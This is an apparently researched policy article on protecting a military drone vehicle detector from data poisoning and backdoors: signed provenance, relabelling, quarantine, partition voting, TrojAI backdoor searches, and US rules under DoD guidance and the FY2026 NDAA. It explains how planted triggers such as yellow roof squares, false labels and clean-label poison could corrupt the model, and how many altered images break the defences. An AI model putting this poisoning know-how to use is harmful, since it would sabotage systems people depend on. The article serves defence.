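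The arrangements mainly protect the data from the companies. They do less to limit what the military's own users can see, and many of those users are allowed to see some secrets but not others. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, gave German the example of an Iraq analyst who has no need to read reports from agents in China. If one model had trained on both sets of reports, the analyst could ask it for the agents' names, because a model's weights carry no permissions for individual documents. Requiring a Secret clearance would not solve this, because the analyst may hold the right clearance and still have no need to know.

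Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual alternative to training. The software searches a library for relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question, without changing the model's weights. The Iraq analyst's library contains no secret reports on China, so the model has none to repeat. The systems that German describes often delete the questions and answers after each session. Raymond's firm and others quoted in the article sell parts of these systems, so they have a reason to stress the danger of training, but their argument holds as long as someone keeps the right documents in each library. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the dilemma to German as a "Catch-22", in which a model with too much data "knows too much" and one with too little cannot do its job.

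The planned tests on unclassified imagery would measure performance, and the public accounts do not mention tests for leaks. The Pentagon could test for leaks without using any secrets. Suppose the developers mix 1,000 invented reports into the training data and testers then try to extract them from the model. If the testers recover 12, the extraction rate is 1.2%, and a similar model trained on 10,000 real reports might reveal about 120 of them. If the testers recover none, the true rate could still be 0.3%, since at that rate they would recover none about 5% of the time ($0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$). The model trained on real reports might then reveal up to 30 of them, and a more skilful attacker might extract more.

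No public report appears to confirm that training on classified data has begun. The May 2026 agreements concern the use of models for purposes such as data synthesis and decision support, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). (Oracle later became the eighth company.) Michael's remarks, which Vincent reported in September, were also about use. He said that, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, and that the first aim was to have several.

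According to Military Times, OpenAI says it does not use data from GenAI.mil to train its public or commercial models. GenAI.mil is an unclassified platform, and the assurance does not cover a model version made only for the military.

### The ACME pilot

Every decision to send something down depends on someone having classified it correctly. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Feinberg ordered a pilot that will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. The secretary of the Air Force has 180 days, until early April 2027, to start a small deployment. The under secretary for intelligence and security will oversee it, according to ExecutiveGov.

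The problems are partly clerical. Hundreds of officials hold original classification authority, the power to decide that a kind of information is secret in the first place. An Air Force notice from August says their outdated programs lead to old documentation and high error rates. For the vehicle detector, one official's guidance might treat the camera's resolution as secret while another's does not mention it, leaving the staff who prepare images for the contractor to guess.

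If the pilot succeeds, ACME would become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all original classification decisions. That could mean a database of officials' decisions, or software that makes some of those decisions. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models it would use or whether it had concerns about using them on sensitive information. On 24 November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) linked ACME to an effort to manage the department's growing volume of classified material.

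Wallin thinks automation could reduce errors, and he expects most information is not sensitive enough for a misclassification to matter much. He worries that the remaining mistakes could happen faster. For example, reviewers who wrongly released 2% of 1,000 images a week would make 20 mistakes, while software that wrongly released 0.5% of 100,000 would make 500. Allies would also receive material sooner, and an adversary who cannot get into American networks might find it on allied ones. Wallin also questioned how short the pilot seemed.

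His other objection is compilation, which he calls an "aggregate" effect. An adversary can work out something sensitive by combining many declassified pieces, and faster declassification supplies more of them. Software that judged each item separately would release both the class list with "bridging vehicle" and the coordinates of the river crossing, and each decision would be correct on its own. A single reference for the whole department might make such combinations easier to find, because it would hold decisions now scattered among hundreds of officials. It is unclear from public accounts whether ACME will look for them.

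## Which controls reduce the risk, and what do current rules require?

The program office can protect the vehicle detector before the images cross to the Secret network, while they are stored there, and after training. American guidance mentions many of the controls below, but the public rules give offices wide discretion over which ones to use.

### Signed records of images and labels

A provenance record lists where an image came from and who has changed it since. An intruder who can edit the images can usually edit the record too, unless each entry carries a signature made with a key the intruder cannot reach. For the vehicle dataset, the record could work as follows:

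1. The supplier signs the hash of each photograph before delivering it.
2. The labelling software checks that signature before it shows the photograph to anyone.
3. The labeller signs the photograph's hash together with the box and class name, using a key on a personal hardware token.
4. The program office checks both signatures before it sends the files up.
5. The guard's operators record the hash of each file that went in beside the hash of the re-encoded file that came out.

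The photographs with yellow squares would fail the check at step 2 or step 4. Changing a class from "tank" to "cargo_truck" after the labeller signed would invalidate the signature. The adversary would have to bribe the labeller, or take over the labeller's computer and change the class before the labeller signed.

Two 64-byte signatures per photograph add only about 13 megabytes to the whole dataset. Managing the keys is harder because crowd workers labelled the Maven images anonymously, and a company that recruits anonymous workers is unlikely to send each of them a hardware token.

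In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued a joint information sheet on AI data security that recommends tracking data provenance, checking hashes and using digital signatures. The sheet is based on the premise that data is a critical part of the AI supply chain at every stage of a system's life, according to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*. The sheet is advice, so a labelling company has to follow it only if a contract requires it.

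### Labelling the images twice

A signature shows who made a label, but a dishonest labeller can sign a false one. The office can test the labels by having a second team, at another company and on another network, label some of the same images. The second team should not see the first team's answers, because people tend to accept an answer they are shown.

Relabelling a random sample of 3,000 images takes 100 hours at two minutes per image. On average, the sample would contain three of the adversary's images. Honest teams also disagree on perhaps 2% of images, which would add about 60 disagreements. A third person could review all the disagreements in about ten minutes and would notice that a few of the "trucks" are tanks with yellow squares on their roofs.

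Relabelling does nothing against clean-label poison, because the second team would agree with the correct labels.

### Quarantine and recall

Because a contractor may discover a break-in late, the office can hold each delivery in a separate store on the Secret network before training on it. If the supplier sends 5,000 images a week and the office holds them for 13 weeks, the store will contain about 65,000 images at any time. During the hold, the office can train one trial detector with the new images and another without them, and compare the two.

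If an enemy introduces a new armoured carrier, the quarantine will keep the detector from learning to recognise it for at least three months. In a war, the office would probably skip the quarantine.

The office needs a record that links each image to its supplier, labeller, delivery date and every model trained on it, so that it can respond to break-ins discovered later. For example, if the contractor reports that an intruder was on its network for three weeks in March, the office might find that 15,000 images from those weeks went into versions 4 and 5 of the detector, and that another office fine-tuned its own model from version 5. It could then withdraw all three models and return to version 3 while it retrains.

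In its AI cybersecurity guide, revised in July 2025, DoD recommends two measures that would help. One is packaging models in containers, which bundle a program with the software it needs and make it easier to return to an earlier version. The other is a notification agreement, a contract term under which a supplier promises to report a compromise. If the contract names somebody to call, the supplier could report a compromise even without knowing which military programme received its work.

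### A validation set from the high side

The office can collect images from the military's drones and have cleared staff label them on the Secret network, instead of relying on the contractor's validation labels.

Suppose the detector finds 92% of the tanks in the contractor's validation set and 84% in the trusted one, with 1,000 tanks in each. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than three percentage points. The military images may be harder because the drones fly higher or the weather is worse, so somebody has to look at the missed tanks. If the detector classifies many of them as trucks, somebody should check the labels.

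Ordinary tanks do not carry yellow squares, so a backdoor would not lower the score on this set. The office could photograph some tanks beside containers, under nets and with coloured panels on their roofs, and compare the detector's errors under each condition. This would test a few dozen plausible triggers out of an unlimited number.

### Voting among separate models

One family of defences offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising poisoned data. The office divides the 100,000 images into 50 separate parts and trains one model on each. All 50 models then vote on what each new picture shows.

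Suppose that 40 models vote "tank" and 10 vote "cargo truck". Each image that an adversary inserted went into only one part, so it could corrupt only one model. In the worst case that model switches from "tank" to "truck", which takes one vote from the winner and gives one to the runner-up, and the gap of 30 shrinks by two. With $a$ votes for the winner, $b$ for the runner-up and $r$ inserted images, the result is safe as long as

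$$a - r > b + r, \quad \text{or} \quad r < \frac{a-b}{2}$$

If 50 models vote 40 to 10 on a picture, fewer than 15 inserted training images cannot change the result. Fourteen can at worst shift the vote to 26 to 24, and a fifteenth can force a tie. This guarantee covers clean-label poison, false labels and triggers because it assumes that each poisoned image can completely control the one model trained on it. It applies to each picture separately, and a picture that splits the models 26 to 24 before any poisoning has no protection.

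The adversary in the example altered 100 existing images and inserted none. If the office assigns images to parts by file number, and the adversary cannot change which part a number belongs to, an altered image still affects only one model. If the office assigns them by a hash of their contents, an altered image can move to another part and so affect two models, the one trained on its old part and the one trained on its new part. The guarantee then covers only seven altered images.

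Either way, 100 altered images is far more than the vote is guaranteed to withstand. If they are spread at random, about 43 of the 50 models are trained on at least one. The attack could still fail, because one or two altered images among 2,000 may be too few to teach a model anything, but the mathematical guarantee no longer rules out success.

Using more models would extend the guarantee. To cover 100 altered images, the winner has to lead by at least 201 votes. If four in five models still voted correctly, the office would need 335 models, each trained on about 300 images. But fewer than four in five would vote correctly, because a model trained on so few images makes many more mistakes.

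This loss of accuracy is the method's main drawback. Levine and Feizi, who proposed the method in 2020, tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures. A vote of 50 models classified about 70% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and a vote of 250 models about 56%. A good single model trained on all the pictures scores well over 90%. A weapon programme would probably not accept such a drop to protect against a few altered images that might not exist.

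The vote is also hard to run on a drone. Fifty detectors of 100 megabytes each take up five gigabytes and need 50 times the computation of a single detector for every frame. They draw slightly different boxes, so the software has to decide which boxes refer to the same vehicle before it can count votes.

The office could still use the 50 models on the ground to check its labels. Each training image would be classified by the 49 models that did not train on it. If 40 of them predict "tank" and the label is "cargo_truck", a person should check the image. This method carries no guarantee and misses clean-label poison, but it lets the drone carry a single detector trained on all the data.

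*Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from Britain's NCSC, lists combining different models and training on different subsets of the data among the ways to make a system more robust. It does not present these as guarantees, and it warns that many defences in the research literature are imperfect or untested outside research.

### Limiting any one source

The office can also divide the images by source. If it buys from five suppliers, each with its own labelling company, and trains a separate group of ten of the 50 models on each supplier's images, a compromised supplier can change at most ten votes, however many images it altered. A result of 40 to 10 would become 30 to 20 at worst. If the office later has to recall that supplier's images, it retrains only those ten models.

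In the vehicle-detector example, a single contractor labelled everything, so the office would first have to split the labelling among several companies. Each model would also learn from only one supplier's pictures, perhaps all taken over the same region, and might do badly in other regions.

The office can use a simpler control even with a single model, by assigning images to labellers at random and capping the number each one handles. A labeller who wants to mislabel every tank beside a container then sees only a few such images.

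### Searching the finished model

When the office has a model but not its training data, as with weights from a commercial developer, it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI for this purpose. Research teams received collections of trained models and had to identify the ones with planted backdoors.

The teams developed two main approaches. One, trigger inversion, searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give the wrong answer. For the vehicle detector, software would look for the smallest patch that makes the detector call every tank in a set of clean pictures a truck, and would run the same search for each of the 20 ordered pairs of classes. If a patch of 16 pixels turns tanks into trucks while every other pair needs several hundred, the office has a reason to investigate.

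Weight analysis is a way to check for backdoors using the numbers in a model file. Researchers train many models, plant backdoors in some of them, and train another program to tell the two groups apart. That program's accuracy may depend on how closely the suspect model resembles the ones it was trained on, so an office checking an unusual detection model might have to build its own set of models with and without backdoors.

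TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, accidental triggers that occur in models trained on clean data and add to the false alarms. If one model in 100 contained a planted backdoor, and a search flagged 90% of those models and 10% of clean ones, only one flagged model in 12 would contain a planted backdoor.

A flag is still useful because a natural trojan is a weakness too. An enemy who discovered the 16-pixel patch could paint it on a tank, however the weakness got into the model. A clean result is weaker evidence, especially for a model whose outside developer may have planted an undetectable backdoor.

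### What the Pentagon's guide asks for

The DoD guide covers every AI system that the Pentagon operates or that a contractor operates for it. It describes three ways an attacker can poison a model: adding data to the original dataset, changing the inputs or labels already there, or interfering with the learning process. The yellow squares and false class names are examples of the second. DoD acknowledges that poisoned data can arrive through the supply chain and that the resulting weakness "may not be easily detectable".

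Appendix B of the guide matches threats to security controls from the government's standard catalogue. Several of the controls it lists for AI models bear on the vehicle dataset:

- AC-4, the control on information flow that guards implement
- SR-4, which covers documenting provenance
- SI-7, which covers checking that software and information have not changed
- SR-8, which covers notification agreements with suppliers
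- SI-20, "tainting", which means planting marked data so that its owner can tell if somebody has stolen it

DoD also tells organisations to control "input and movement between the environments" in which developers build models, and to use manual and automated code reviews. These reviews would find a malicious script but not a wrong class name.

The DoD guide "does not delve into classification differences", the most important question for this transfer, except to refer systems that handle the most sensitive intelligence to existing policies. It has no separate advice for a dataset that contractors label on an unclassified network and a program office then uses for training at Secret.

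The guide is also largely optional. All Pentagon systems need authorisation, but DoD lets stakeholders decide which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible. The guide does not apply to systems already in use, although DoD encourages offices to apply it when they update those systems. An office could keep a list of its suppliers, check every hash from the moment it received the files, use an authorised network for training, and still train the detector on the adversary's 100 images.

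The first version of the guide dates from July 2024, and the July 2025 revision mainly added controls for assessing models. No third version appears to be public. In July 2026, the online library of the Pentagon's chief information officer still listed the guide, without a version number or date. The guide builds on the Pentagon's long-standing Risk Management Framework, but in September 2025 the War Department announced a newer approach, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which includes "threat-informed testing". It is unclear how the guide's controls fit into the new construct.

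### What Congress has ordered

Congress addressed AI security in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the relevant sections.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (AGORA, 2025) requires a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity that covers threats including model tampering and supply-chain attacks. Congress did not list data poisoning among the threats, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* summarises the section as if it had. An attack on a labelling contractor would probably count as a supply-chain attack anyway.

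Section 1513 of the FY2026 NDAA orders a security framework for AI that the Pentagon buys. The framework must cover supply chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The technology to be protected includes a system's weights and the data that developers used to build it. The Pentagon must then write the framework's requirements into contract rules or take similar action.

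This is the closest American law comes to addressing the vehicle detector's problem, but its effect depends on details the Pentagon has yet to settle. The rules will apply to companies that hold a Pentagon contract or other agreement to develop, deploy, store or host such technology. They would probably cover a labelling company that the office hires directly. A crowd-work platform that labels images for another contractor has no agreement with the Pentagon, so the main contractor would have to pass the requirements on to it. A firm that only sells the office existing photographs may not count as developing the technology.

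Congress also told the Pentagon to prioritize the most capable AI systems and to weigh security against the harm of slowing development. A modest five-class detector may therefore be a low priority.

The framework is supposed to extend existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how contractors protect sensitive government information. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the certification's second phase, which was due to start in November, and began a review meant to lower barriers for smaller companies. Contractors still have to assess themselves under the first phase. The companies the review is meant to help include labelling startups, whose networks might be the easiest for an intruder to enter.

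A third provision, covered in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), requires a team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, with rules on performance, documentation, testing and security. Only "major" systems must be assessed, and a system needs at least 500 users a year to count as major. If 30 drones carry the vehicle detector and each has a crew of four, the detector has 120 users and does not have to be assessed.

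| Section | What it orders | Deadline | Treatment of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Cybersecurity policy for all Pentagon AI | Policy by 16 June 2026, report to Congress by 31 August 2026 | Names supply-chain attacks and model tampering |
| 1513 | Security framework and contract rules for AI suppliers | Progress update by 16 June 2026, no date for the framework | Names data poisoning and covers development data |
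| 1533 | Standard assessment of AI models | Framework by 1 June 2027, major systems assessed by 1 January 2028 | No specific mention |

The policy and the report under section 1512 do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon met those deadlines. The July 2026 list in the chief information officer's library includes no new AI security policy, though some memos there can be opened only with a government identity card. In August the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reported that the department still owed Congress the report.

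Lawfare, a website on national security law, suggested in February 2026 that the Pentagon's emphasis on acceleration could make the model assessments focus less on safety than the text of the law implies. It reported more agreement between Congress and the Pentagon on protecting AI from cyberattack, which makes section 1513 more likely than the assessment requirement to bring stricter checks on data suppliers.

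A House Armed Services Committee draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which might help one office learn that another had received bad data. Congress was still negotiating the bill in mid-November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### Who tests the whole path?

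Assessors test whether the guard enforces its rules, evaluators measure how often the finished detector is right, and cybersecurity staff scan the software around the model for known vulnerabilities. Under the DoD guide, a model does not need its own authorisation to operate. Its test results and security evidence go into the file for the system that hosts it, and an authorising official decides whether the risk is acceptable. DoD says this official is not responsible for the model's performance but should consider the test results when deciding.

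Each of these people could do their job properly while the 100 altered images went from the contractor's network into the detector. A test of the whole path would have to follow harmless marked records along the same route:

1. Testers photograph 200 cars carrying a printed blue pattern that exists nowhere else, and label them "bus".
2. They slip the pictures into a delivery on the contractor's network, without warning the staff who handle it afterwards.
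3. They note which pictures pass the guard and whether any person or program raises an alarm.
4. On the Secret network, they look for the pictures in the training set. They have to match the images by appearance, because re-encoding changes the hashes.
5. They train one detector with the marked pictures and another without, and show both of them new photographs of cars with the pattern.
6. They tell the program office that the delivery was compromised, and time how long it takes to find every copy and every model trained on it.
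7. They delete the pictures and the test detectors.

If the detector trained on the marked pictures labels 85 of 100 patterned cars as buses and the other detector labels only two of them as buses, the data got through and changed the model. Repeating step 5 with 25, 50 and 100 pictures would show how many marked pictures an adversary needs. That measurement would replace the guessed probability in the air-gap example.

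Such a test needs permission from the contractor, the guard's operators and the office on the Secret network, and none of them controls the whole route. The testers would also have to make sure the marked pictures aren't used to train any detector that flies.

Public test policy comes close to this but does not require it. DoD calls for testing AI in realistic contested conditions to confirm that supply-chain threats are under control, and its recommended controls include penetration testing, in which testers act as attackers. Its control on tainting uses marked data to detect information leaving an organisation, not bad data entering it. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* describes a June 2026 presidential order that agencies test national security AI for security and reliability. The fiscal 2026 act also calls for testing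 standards for common uses such as object detection, and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) quotes criteria that range from performance to "trustworthiness".

A tracer test would fit under any of these headings, but none of the public texts calls for one. The guide refers to test manuals that the Pentagon's research and engineering office had not yet published, and these or a classified document might call for one. In the meantime, an office could run the recall drill in step 6 on its own, because the drill needs no marked pictures or access to the contractor's network. The office could pick an old delivery, pretend that the supplier has just reported a break-in, and check whether its records identify every model that used the images.
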